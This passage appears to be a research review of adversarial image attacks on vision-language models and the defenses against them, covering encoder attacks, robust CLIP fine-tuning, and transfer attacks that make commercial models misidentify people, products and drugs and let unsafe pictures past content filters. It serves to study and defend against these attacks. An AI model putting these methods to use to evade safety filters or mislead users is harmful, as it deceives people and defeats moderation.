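Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, reduced the computation by attacking the image encoder alone, which holds 1.6 to 18% of the parameters in the four open VLMs they tested. Their targeted attack moves the image's vector toward that of a randomly chosen target picture. It minimizes the mean squared difference between the two vectors instead of maximizing their cosine similarity, so it tries to match their lengths as well as their directions. The untargeted attack moves the vector as far as possible from its original position.

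They ran both attacks for 50 steps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Each VLM then described each altered image in one sentence. For targeted attacks, a separate language model judged whether the description matched the target; for untargeted attacks, it judged whether the description differed in meaning from the original one. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 |
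| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

These budgets are large. On the usual scale, 0.05 is about 13/255 and 0.20 is 51/255. Zini and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but Schlarmann and colleagues think an attentive user could notice a change of just 4/255.

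Zini and colleagues describe Phi-3.5-Vision as highly robust to targeted attacks, but their results support this only weakly. The success rate did not rise when the budget quadrupled, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. An attacker who can shift every pixel value by 51 levels has a great deal of freedom, so a 1.6% success rate more likely means that the search got stuck than that the model is robust. The attack also ran for only 50 steps, while Schlarmann and Hein needed thousands. The loss may be another problem, since the squared difference weights every entry of the vector equally, including any that don't affect the language model's output. The untargeted results are more convincing, although they depend on a small language model to judge when two descriptions differ.

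Attackers can also alter images in ways that weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests.

### Attacks on models that act as judges

Developers also use VLMs to score images for quality or for compliance with safety rules. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, attacked three kinds of judge. The first asks a single question, such as "Does this figure show a red car?", and uses the model's probability of answering "Yes" as the score:

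$$s = P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{image}, \text{question})$$

The second kind breaks the request into smaller questions about objects, attributes and relations, then combines the answers. The third asks the model for a rating.

The attacker wants to raise the score, and small changes to the image could do this for all three kinds of judge. But the attacker can change only the image, not the judge's questions, and an attack designed for one kind of scoring may work poorly on another. Attacks adapted from earlier work therefore often had a limited effect. For all three kinds of judge, a high score usually depends on the model finding certain things in the image, and the team's own attack exploits this. It raises the probability of "Yes" across a range of simple questions and moves the model's internal activity toward its average for high-scoring images. The team reports that this attack raised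 scores more and worked better across different judges.

A successful attack could move an image generator up a public leaderboard or get an unsafe picture past a filter. It could also corrupt training if a developer uses the judge's scores as rewards. Wang and colleagues present these as possible uses, not actual incidents.

### Making the encoder robust

Adversarially training a whole VLM from scratch takes more computing power than most researchers have. Most defenders instead fine-tune (briefly continue training) only the CLIP encoder and then put it back into the VLM.

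Mao and colleagues introduced the first such method, TeCoA, in 2023. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), ordinary adversarial training ruins CLIP's ability to classify new categories because it breaks the match between images and captions. TeCoA keeps the captions in the loss. For an attacked image $z$ with label $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

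As in other adversarial training, PGD computes an adversarial image $z$. The model is then trained to place the vector for $z$ closer to the correct caption's vector than to those of the other captions. The original version used only two PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 1/255, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025). Later researchers mostly use ten steps, which Schlarmann and colleagues found to work better.

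Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with TeCoA. It trains with only the ImageNet class names as captions, so it can distort the vectors of images of other things. TeCoA training at 4/255 reduced CLIP's clean accuracy on car models from 77.9% to 37.9%. The loss also does not depend on the length of the image vector. Multiplying a vector by ten leaves its cosine similarities unchanged, but VLMs such as LLaVA use the vector without normalizing it, so this change would give their language models inputs unlike any they were trained on.

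FARE, the method proposed in *Robust CLIP*, uses no labels or captions. It trains the new encoder $\phi$ to give every attacked version of an image nearly the same vector that the original encoder $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ gave the clean image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

The clean image is one of the allowed versions, so a low loss also keeps clean vectors close to their old positions. A developer can therefore swap in the new encoder without retraining the rest of the VLM. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that if an image's vector moves by a distance $d$, its cosine similarity to any caption changes by at most $2d/\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2$. For example, if the original vector has length 10 and moves by 0.1, no similarity changes by more than 0.02. The bound also covers captions for categories absent from the training images.

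FARE training took two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The next table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. The captioning columns give CIDEr scores on COCO, and the question columns give accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. The number after each method's name is the perturbation budget used in training.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 2/255 | Questions, 4/255 |
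| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

These numbers come from strong attacks, which ran for 100 steps against each of several correct captions or answers in turn. The team then repeated the attacks with more precise arithmetic on the images that had held up. For the questions, they also tried to force specific wrong answers. Both methods give LLaVA real robustness, and FARE usually loses less clean performance than TeCoA. But even with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, attacks at that budget reduced the captioning score by 60% and made LLaVA miss more than two-thirds of the questions.

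The encoders did much better against attacks that try to make the model output an exact sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target sentences on 25 images each, with 10,000 steps per attack. LLaVA with the original encoder produced the target every time, even at 2/255. It never did so at 2/255 or 4/255 with either encoder trained at 4/255. Attacks at 4/255 on the encoders trained at 2/255 succeeded in 3.3% of cases for TeCoA and 2.0% for FARE.

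Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that such attacks are "no longer possible" with their encoder, which goes further than the evidence. No successes in 150 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and the test used perturbations no larger than 4/255. An attacker may also not need the model to produce an exact sentence, and the untargeted results show that wrong captions and answers are still easy to cause.

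Robust encoders have other drawbacks. LLaVA's score on a test of whether it reports objects that aren't in the picture fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and to 72.2 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. CLIP's accuracy on 13 classification datasets outside ImageNet fell from 73.1% to 61.1% with FARE. Under attack at 4/255, its accuracy with FARE was 32.4%, compared with zero for the original encoder.

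### Newer training methods

Later fine-tuning methods mostly combine the two ideas, using text to guide the encoder while keeping it close to the original. PMG-AFT penalizes differences between the new encoder's class probabilities and those of the original CLIP. AdvFLYP trains the encoder on web images and captions while pushing its vectors and probabilities toward the original's. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) limits how far each image's vector may drift, based on how the original text encoder responds near that image.

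Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, replace TeCoA's class names with full captions. A caption such as "a crane is lifting a large piece of concrete" describes much more than a class name, which should help with tasks other than classification. Their loss moves an attacked image's vector toward its own caption and away from the most similar caption of another image in the batch. A second term, the same squared distance as in FARE, keeps the image's vector near its original position. They report better results than earlier methods on classification, captioning and question answering under attack at 2/255. As with FARE, a developer only has to replace the encoder.

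Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that this convenience limits what fine-tuning can achieve, because an encoder that has to stay close to CLIP's original vectors can't rearrange them to make them harder to attack. They therefore took encoders adversarially trained at a much larger scale, without that restriction, and trained the rest of LLaVA to work with them.

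To choose an encoder without training a full VLM each time, they first learned a single matrix $W$ that maps the robust encoder's vectors as closely as possible onto CLIP's:

$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \left(1 - \cos(\phi_{\text{CLIP}}(x_i),\, W\phi_{\text{robust}}(x_i))\right)$$

where $B$ is the number of images in a batch. They then tested whether the mapped vectors still matched the right captions under attack at 1/255. Encoders that had undergone adversarial training on huge collections of images and captions did well. Encoders trained only on labeled ImageNet photographs did much worse, even though they resist attacks on ImageNet itself.

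Under strong attack, LLaVA scored an average of 28 CIDEr points higher on captions and 11.7% higher on questions with the better encoders than with replacement encoders such as FARE. The improvement requires retraining the connection and the language model, which FARE avoids. Part of it may also come from the larger encoders and far larger training sets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the restriction.

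Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the VLM itself, computing attacks through the whole model while training the language model and the connection between the encoder and the language model. This added another 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3% on question answering when they started from a robust encoder, but lowered both clean and attacked performance when they started from ordinary CLIP. A plausible reason is that the training leaves the encoder unchanged, so once an attack has moved the image's vector to that of a different scene, the language model has little information left to recover the right answer.

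Double Visual Defense, a 2025 method, applies adversarial training from the start, first to the encoder on large amounts of data and then during the VLM's instruction training. Fu and Zhang's 2026 survey, *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, reports that the method greatly improves robustness. This research follows the same direction as earlier work on classifiers, where most of the progress came from more data and larger networks.

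### Defenses that leave the model unchanged

Test-time defenses process each image or question when it arrives and leave the model's weights unchanged, so a developer can add them to a finished model. They usually lower clean accuracy very little. However, they resemble the randomized and purifying defenses that failed under adaptive attack, so their scores mean little unless the reader knows whether the attacker took the defense into account.

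*T-VSS* (Jang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) defends CLIP as a classifier. It makes 63 randomly altered copies of each image and computes a vector for each of the 64 versions. It then finds the few directions in which the copies' vectors differ most from the original's, and searches within those directions for a single shift to all 64 vectors that makes CLIP's predictions more confident. After applying the shift, it averages the predictions, giving more weight to versions that agree with the others. The table compares this method with other test-time defenses on eight datasets, for a medium-sized CLIP model attacked at 4/255 with 100 PGD steps.

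| Defense | What it does | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| TTC | adds a counteracting change to the image | 58.9% | 4.5% |
| ET3 | also adjusts the pixels | 54.8% | 5.6% |
| Simple ensemble | averages predictions over altered copies | 58.4% | 31.8% |
| R-TPT | adjusts the text prompts | 61.1% | 39.9% |
| TTP | adds and adjusts padding around the image | 61.2% | 42.9% |
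| T-VSS | shifts the image vectors | 60.4% | 45.8% |

For this comparison, Jang and colleagues computed every attack on undefended CLIP, and they state that the attacker doesn't know about the defense. The scores therefore measure how well each method handles images prepared for a different system, not its white-box robust accuracy. They are useful for judging protection against an attacker who downloads CLIP and expects to face it undefended.

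On a dataset of aircraft models, a smaller CLIP network with T-VSS classified 20.3% of attacked images correctly, but only 18.0% of clean ones. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so the 20.3% figure overstates the defense's robustness. PGD uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, so the defense may be picking up a clue to that label from the change.

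The simple ensemble's 31.8% suggests that much of the protection comes from averaging over random copies, the kind of defense that EOT attacks defeated in 2018. T-VSS adds more steps, but it would have little to correct if an attacker caused most of the 64 copies to receive the same wrong label.

For the same reason, T-VSS's higher score does not show that it is a better defense than FARE. With the same large CLIP model, T-VSS reached 53.8% at 4/255 and FARE reached 32.4% on a different set of datasets. But FARE's score comes from attacks on the defended encoder itself.

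Fu and Zhang make a similar comparison and conclude that training-free defenses show more promise than fine-tuning. In their table, the best training-free defense, COLA, averages 46.2% accuracy under attack over nine datasets, while TeCoA averages 21.1% and FARE 17.8%. COLA moves an attacked image's vector toward the region occupied by the captions of the candidate classes. The tests used ten PGD steps at 1/255, and the survey mentions no attack designed for the individual defenses.

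Even without adaptation, a stronger attack can greatly change such results. TTC, another training-free defense, scored 65.8% on Caltech101, a dataset of common objects, in Fu and Zhang's table. It scored only 8.4% on the same dataset when Jang and colleagues tested it against an attack with four times the budget and ten times as many steps. The two tests used slightly different CLIP models, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

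Malik and colleagues found that strong random transformations of the image raised an ordinary LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models. Their attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know that the user transforms the image first. The result shows that these adversarial changes are fragile, but new ones computed with the transformations in mind might still work. Such an attack defeated random resizing, a very similar defense.

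Xu and colleagues tested their defense, PDA, against an adaptive attack. PDA varies the question and leaves the image unchanged. A language model rewrites the question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions. The VLM answers all fifteen, the language model combines the answers for each version, and a majority vote among the five results decides the final answer. If an attack has made LLaVA mistake a T-shirt for jeans, for example, one of PDA's questions might be which part of the body the garment covers.

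At 2/255, PDA raised LLaVA's attacked accuracy on VQAv2 from 45% to 75%. On ImageNet-D, a set of generated pictures of objects in unusual settings, accuracy rose from 25% to 57%. Xu and colleagues then averaged the attack's gradient over random rewordings, random splits of the question, or both. Accuracy with PDA was still 70 to 74% on VQAv2 and 53 to 55% on ImageNet-D.

These results are better evidence than scores against an attacker unaware of the defense, but the attack seems weak. Undefended LLaVA still answered 45% of questions correctly at 2/255 and 39% at 8/255. Schlarmann and colleagues reduced the same model to 2.9% on the same dataset at 2/255. The two teams scored answers differently (LLaVA's clean accuracy is 86% in one test and 74.5% in the other), but that can't explain most of the gap. An attack that leaves an undefended model with nearly half its accuracy can't show how robust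 a defended one is.

The full PDA method also increased the time per image from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds on a larger version of LLaVA. In the same VQAv2 test, LLaVA with the FARE encoder scored 70% under attack without extra questions, though its clean accuracy was 83%, compared with 87% for PDA.

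## Attack trials on commercial vision-language models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main models secret, but an attacker can compute an adversarial example on public encoders and hope it transfers to GPT or Claude.

### Why the attack can transfer

The attacker starts with a source image, which people will see, and a target, which the model should perceive instead. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same objective as the attack on CLIP's encoder, but sums similarity to the target across several public encoders. It also alters the image at random during the search, which improves transfer.

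Averaging the gradients of several encoders favors image changes that work on all of them. Suppose each encoder's gradient has a part common to all encoders and a private part of the same length, unrelated to the others' private parts. One encoder's gradient then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the common part. Averaging over four encoders keeps the common part intact and halves the private part, which raises the similarity to 0.89. An unknown encoder that shares the common part will therefore respond more strongly to a change along the averaged gradient. Averaging would not help if the encoders had nothing in common.

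One answer is that they learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues found evidence of this in classifiers, and Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, looked for it in VLMs. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same set of images. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two layers' vectors for those images, with each column shifted to average zero, then

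$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

Nie and colleagues used 1,000 captioned photographs to compare the last five layers of two CLIP models with those of two open VLMs. Several late layers were similar, and some pairs of earlier layers matched better than the final ones. Most previous attacks had matched only final-layer vectors. When the team matched several late layers of the image encoders instead, average success on six commercial models rose from 60.7% to 71.2%. This supports the idea of shared features, though nobody outside the companies can directly measure the similarity to a commercial model.

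In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) show that ten vision encoders attend to different parts of the same image, and argue that an attack wastes effort on regions the commercial model ignores. Their method covers parts of an image in turn, records how a VLM's description changes, and concentrates the attack on the parts that matter most. The attack succeeded up to 97% of the time when they probed the commercial model and up to 93% when they probed an open one. These are best-case figures, but they suggest that differences in what models attend to are only a small obstacle to an attack.

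Shared training data may explain why public and commercial encoders have similar features, since both probably learn from overlapping collections of web images. Stevinson and colleagues found in toy networks that training data can strongly affect transfer. Testing this explanation on a commercial model would require changing its training data, which only its developer can do.

A third explanation is that the perturbation contains a faint picture of the target, which any competent model might recognize. Zhang and colleagues started from a random image and adjusted it until public encoders matched it to the text "Elon Musk is smoking". A figure resembling Musk with a cigarette appeared, along with fragments of the words. When they asked Grok 4.2 for a new picture based on this image, it produced a realistic image of Musk smoking. Nie and colleagues also found outlines of the target in amplified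 perturbations. The outlines were clearer for their own attack than for weaker ones, but the paper shows only three examples.

The size of the changes also fits this account. Schlarmann and Hein's white-box attack could make an open model output a chosen sentence at 1/255 if it ran long enough. Zhang and colleagues' attempts to make commercial models name a chosen person almost never worked at 4/255. Exploiting one model's quirks may take only a tiny change, while drawing something that many models recognize takes a larger one. However, the two attacks had different goals, so the comparison isn't clean. The three accounts are also compatible with each other.

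### From classifiers to chatbots

Zhang and colleagues trace the method to two 2016 papers. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow studied transfer between machine-learning models, and Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed attacking several models at once. In 2023, researchers attacked Google's chatbot Bard in a similar way. According to Nie and colleagues, that attack also combined several public models with altered copies of the image.

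In 2025, Kai Hu and colleagues reported that image changes computed on public CLIP models transferred to commercial VLMs. Li and colleagues reported the same that year for their method, M-Attack, and claimed over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 in their paper's title.

Later models were harder to fool with the same methods. In Nie and colleagues' tests, M-Attack fooled GPT-5.4 on only 29.1% of images. The two papers may have scored success differently, so the newer model may not account for the whole drop. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) gives a closer comparison. The researchers altered both images and captions, then asked models whether they matched. Their best attack fooled the small models GPT-4.1 nano and mini about 73% and 72% of the time, but GPT-5 nano and mini only 35% and 50%. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) describes basic transfer attacks as less effective on commercial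 models than on open ones, and attributes this to a larger gap between commercial models and the public encoders.

### Six production models in May 2026

Most of this earlier work measured whether a model would misdescribe an image. Zhang and colleagues studied what an attacker could make a user believe as a result. People ask chatbots whether a photograph is real or which product to buy, and assume the model sees what they see. An attacker who makes that assumption false can present a falsehood as the model's own judgment, which the paper calls "AI authority laundering".

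The team planned each attack by imagining someone who could swap the picture outright, so that the user sees the source image and the model sees the target image. Such an attack can only produce answers the model would give if it were openly shown the target. For example, no picture will make a model with access to current news name a living person when someone asks who died today. But if the source is a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire and the target is a portrait of Elon Musk, the attacker can ask "who is it?" The model answers "Elon Musk", and anyone reading the exchange will connect the name with the headline.

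Zhang and colleagues chose a basic attack, PGD on an ensemble of public CLIP models, to establish a lower limit on what attackers can do. They ran it for 15,000 steps, with a budget of 8/255 unless noted otherwise. The six main target models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick, although one test used a different version of Gemini.

In that test, they altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events, including the moon landing and the September 11 attacks, to match the phrase "fake news". They asked each model five times whether each event was real. In another test, they altered photographs of ten public figures to match each of the other nine, then asked the models to name the person in each of the 90 resulting images. Claude and GPT refuse to identify people in photographs, so this test excluded them.

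| Model | Historical events called fake | Named the attacker's chosen person | Failed to name the real person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | – | – |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 22.2% | 84.4% |

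Zhang and colleagues write that every model except Claude called the events fake in a majority of cases, but their figure for Qwen is 47.5%. Each model gave 40 answers, so Qwen was only two answers short of a majority.

The paper gives no results for the unaltered photographs or for photographs with random noise of the same strength, so the first column is hard to interpret. The attacked photographs had been altered, and ChatGPT explained its answer for one by saying that the image "appears altered / synthetic". In a separate check, three models identified the manipulated image in a pair by its visible noise. Some of the "fake" answers may therefore be reactions to the noise rather than to the attacker's phrase. Such answers would still mislead a user who asked whether the event happened, but they would be weaker evidence that the attacker controls what the model perceives.

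The identity test is better evidence of control, because noise alone would not make a model identify someone as one particular celebrity out of ten. It also shows that hiding a person's identity is much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. Attacks worked better when the two people had the same gender, and images of men altered so that the model would identify them as women had the lowest success rate, 23%. The test included only four women and six men, so poses or lighting could explain that difference.

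Tests of content filters gave similar results. Image generators that had refused to edit any of a set of explicit pictures accepted most of the altered versions, and two commercial filters no longer flagged the altered versions. One generator also accepted most requests involving public figures that it would otherwise have refused. The edited pictures usually still showed the original subject. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the part of the system that approves requests relies on the image's vector, which the attack changes, while the part that draws the result follows the visible content.

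The shopping tests were individual cases and did not measure success rates. All the models preferred a well-known watch to one costing about a ninth as much, but they all recommended the cheaper watch after the researchers altered its image to match a luxury brand. In the opposite test, the researchers used a perturbation budget of only 4/255 to make a competitor's smartwatch look like a toy to the models. The paper's main text says most models changed their recommendation, while a caption says all of them did.

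### Honest answers about the wrong picture

In the recognition and shopping cases, the model misidentified what was in the image, and its answer was consistent with that error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training a model to refuse harmful requests is irrelevant to these attacks. Such training teaches a model to decline requests it recognizes as prohibited, and here it recognizes none. For example, a model that mistakes a drug for a prenatal supplement and says it is safe in pregnancy is giving an answer that would be helpful if the identification were right.

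Refusals blocked one kind of attack, but not reliably. Claude and GPT-5.4 declined to name anyone in a news article about a drug arrest, so an attack designed to implicate Musk had no effect on them. However, when the researchers altered an article about the death of a South Korean actor, both models named Musk in every attempt, even though the article gave the actor's name.

Checking the web may not help either, because the same altered image can mislead a search engine. Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump. Zhang and colleagues report that even a screenshot of one of their altered images is enough to mislead such a search.

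### Limits of the May 2026 study

Zhang and colleagues chose the images and targets by hand, and the attacks sometimes needed careful choices to work. In the identity test, they used all 90 pairings instead of selecting the successful ones, but those pairings come from just ten photographs. The results show that an attacker who prepares carefully can mislead these models, but they don't measure how often an attack on an arbitrary picture would work.

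Written text in an image made the attack harder, probably because the models read it well. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. They had to alter the whole screenshot, including the text, and even then the model identified the correct person when asked what the article said. Pictures of medicine packages required a budget of 32/255, four times the usual. At that strength, five of the six models said on all five tries that an acne drug that causes severe birth defects was safe in pregnancy. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the drug and gave a warning.

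At a limit of 8/255, some changes are barely noticeable and others are fairly obvious, especially in high-resolution images. The researchers limited the size of the changes but did not otherwise try to hide them, so a more careful attacker could probably make them harder to see. They tested only models, so they did not measure how many users would notice the changes or believe the answers, which matters because the study is about what users can be led to believe.

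Long answers can also expose the error. When Grok recommended a worn-out pair of shoes over a new pair, it praised their "Air Jordan styling", although the pictured shoes had no brand. An attacker who writes the question can often prevent this by asking for a one-sentence answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that developers encourage models to describe the image in their answers. This would help a user who compares the explanation with the picture, but not an automated system that acts on the answer.

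### Newer models and stronger attacks

Tests published since then cover more images and use stronger attacks. Nie and colleagues paired 1,000 source photographs with 1,000 randomly chosen targets, so their results don't depend on hand-picked pairs. The model being tested describes the altered image and the target image, and an attack succeeds if another language model rates the two descriptions as at least moderately similar. With perturbations limited to 16/255, their attack succeeded on an average of 77.1% of images across ten commercial models, ranging from 62.3% for MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for Grok 4.3. M-Attack, using the same public encoders, averaged 36.2%.

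Much of that success comes from the perturbation budget of 16/255, which is twice what Zhang and colleagues normally used. At 8/255, average success on six of the models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%, and success on Claude 4.6 fell from 81.6% to 40%.

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models in August 2026, again with 1,000 pairs and a budget of 16/255. Their attack matches parts of the two images as well as the images as a whole, and computes its changes on copies with different brightness and color. The table compares it with two earlier attacks.

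| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Newer models show little sign of solving the problem. The new attack succeeded on 69.6% of images with GPT-5.5 and 82.2% with Claude Opus 4.8, and the next generation from OpenAI and Anthropic did somewhat better. For Gemini, the rate rose from 77.6% with 3.5 Flash to 81.2% with 3.7 Flash. Success rates often differ more between attacks than between model generations. Testing GPT-5.6 Luna with only the earlier methods would have given a failure rate of 25% instead of 56%.

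These percentages are less precise than they look. Nie and colleagues got 46.5% with M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5.4, while Jia and colleagues got 38.3% with the same attack, model and budget. Their setups differed in several ways, including the public encoders they used. For an attack to count as a success, the two descriptions also need only roughly match, as scored by a language model that makes mistakes. An attacker who needs a specific false answer would probably succeed less often, and one who only wants to hide what a picture shows would succeed more often.

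Nie and colleagues tested that last goal on content moderation. On unaltered unsafe images, GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 detected 65.7%, averaged over four categories. On the attacked versions, the rates fell to 9.1% and 1.0%. The models often described an innocent scene to justify their decision.

Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably protect it from the attack. With GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort, a difference small enough that it may be due to chance.

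Simple image processing helped somewhat more. Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded on an average of 85.5% of 100 pairs across six commercial models. This fell to 80.3% when they compressed the images as JPEG files, 60.5% with a filter that replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighborhood, and 58.7% with DISCO, a trained purifier. They did not adapt the attack to these defenses, and an adapted attack would probably succeed more often, as it did against the purifiers that earlier researchers broke.

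### Images meant to change a model's conduct

All these attacks change what a model perceives. Other attacks use an image to change how a model behaves, for example by jailbreaking it or making it follow instructions hidden in the image (prompt injection). Zhang and colleagues report that such images transfer unreliably between models. They cite *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) and a 2025 paper by Gupta and colleagues on why some attacks transfer and others don't.

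They attribute the difference to what each attack has to exploit. An attack that makes a model misread a picture relies on visual representations that many models share. An attack that uses an image to change a model's behavior must also push its language model toward a particular response, and language models and their safety training differ between companies. This explanation seems plausible, but Zhang and colleagues did not run both kinds of attack on the same commercial models, so their study doesn't test it.

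They are also inconsistent about what the models share. When they compare the two kinds of attack, they refer to "low-level perceptual representations", but elsewhere they say the changes work at the level of "semantic concepts". The outline of Musk with a cigarette fits the second description better, as do Nie and colleagues' results with late layers.

Jailbreaks transfer poorly, but this is only partly reassuring. Someone who wants prohibited pictures may not need to change a model's behavior, because misreading the input was enough to make several image generators produce them.

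## Trials on physical objects, vehicles and software agents

In the trials on commercial models, the attacker sent an image file and so controlled its pixel values. An attacker who prints a picture or puts a sticker on a road sign has much less control, because a camera produces new pixel values that depend on its position.

Distance can greatly weaken an attack. If a sign fills 100 by 100 pixels from 10 meters away, it fills only 25 by 25 from 40 meters. Each pixel then averages the area that 16 pixels covered before, so a pattern that alternated from one pixel to the next disappears. A change of angle distorts the pattern, and changes in light shift its colors. Printers can't reproduce every color, and the camera adds noise. The attacker also can't alter the background, which changes as a vehicle moves.

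### Early trials with printed images

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether ordinary adversarial examples still work when photographed. They printed images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone under normal indoor light, and cropped the photographs. They then ran the cropped photographs through the same ImageNet classifier they had used to compute the attacks. The table shows accuracy at a budget of 16/255, with 102 randomly chosen images for each attack. The last column is the share of successful attacks that printing and photographing undid.

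| Attack | Attacked files | Photos of attacked images | Photos of clean images | Attacks undone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step (fast gradient sign) | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Many steps, untargeted | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Many steps, toward the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The most effective attack on image files became the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps exploit finer patterns, which the camera destroys more easily. An attacker can also choose which images to use. When the team selected images whose files already fooled the classifier with high confidence, the classifier correctly labeled only 5.1% of the photos from the one-step attack.

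Kurakin and colleagues did not account for the camera when computing these attacks, so a better attack could lower accuracy further. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with an attack that accounts for printing and photography. With perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, the attack reduced accuracy to zero in many cases. Printing caused more difficulty than the camera did.

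The 2016 photographs all came from a camera pointed almost straight at the page. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles. They attacked photographs of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 meters, which for such small signs corresponds to a few meters on the road. They ran YOLO, a detector that both locates and labels objects in a scene, on the results. At 0.5 meters, it found 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered by a many-step attack. At 1.5 meters, it found 28% and 27%, so the attack no longer had a visible effect.

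This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The detector missed most of the clean signs at 1.5 meters, so the attack had few detections to prevent. A coarser attack, computed on a different model, worked better from farther away. It lowered detection from 67% to 47% at 0.5 meters and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 meters. Lu and colleagues also used attacks that weren't designed for a moving camera. They asked whether anyone could construct an example that works under most viewing conditions, and thought that if not, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

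### Optimizing over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, soon constructed such examples. For this purpose, they invented Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the averaging method that later broke randomized defenses. In this case, the attacker averages over simulated views of the altered object:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(y^*\mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'),t(x))\right]$$

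Here $t$ is a randomly chosen view, $y^*$ is the target label, and $d$ measures how different the altered and original objects look in that view. A larger λ makes the alteration subtler.

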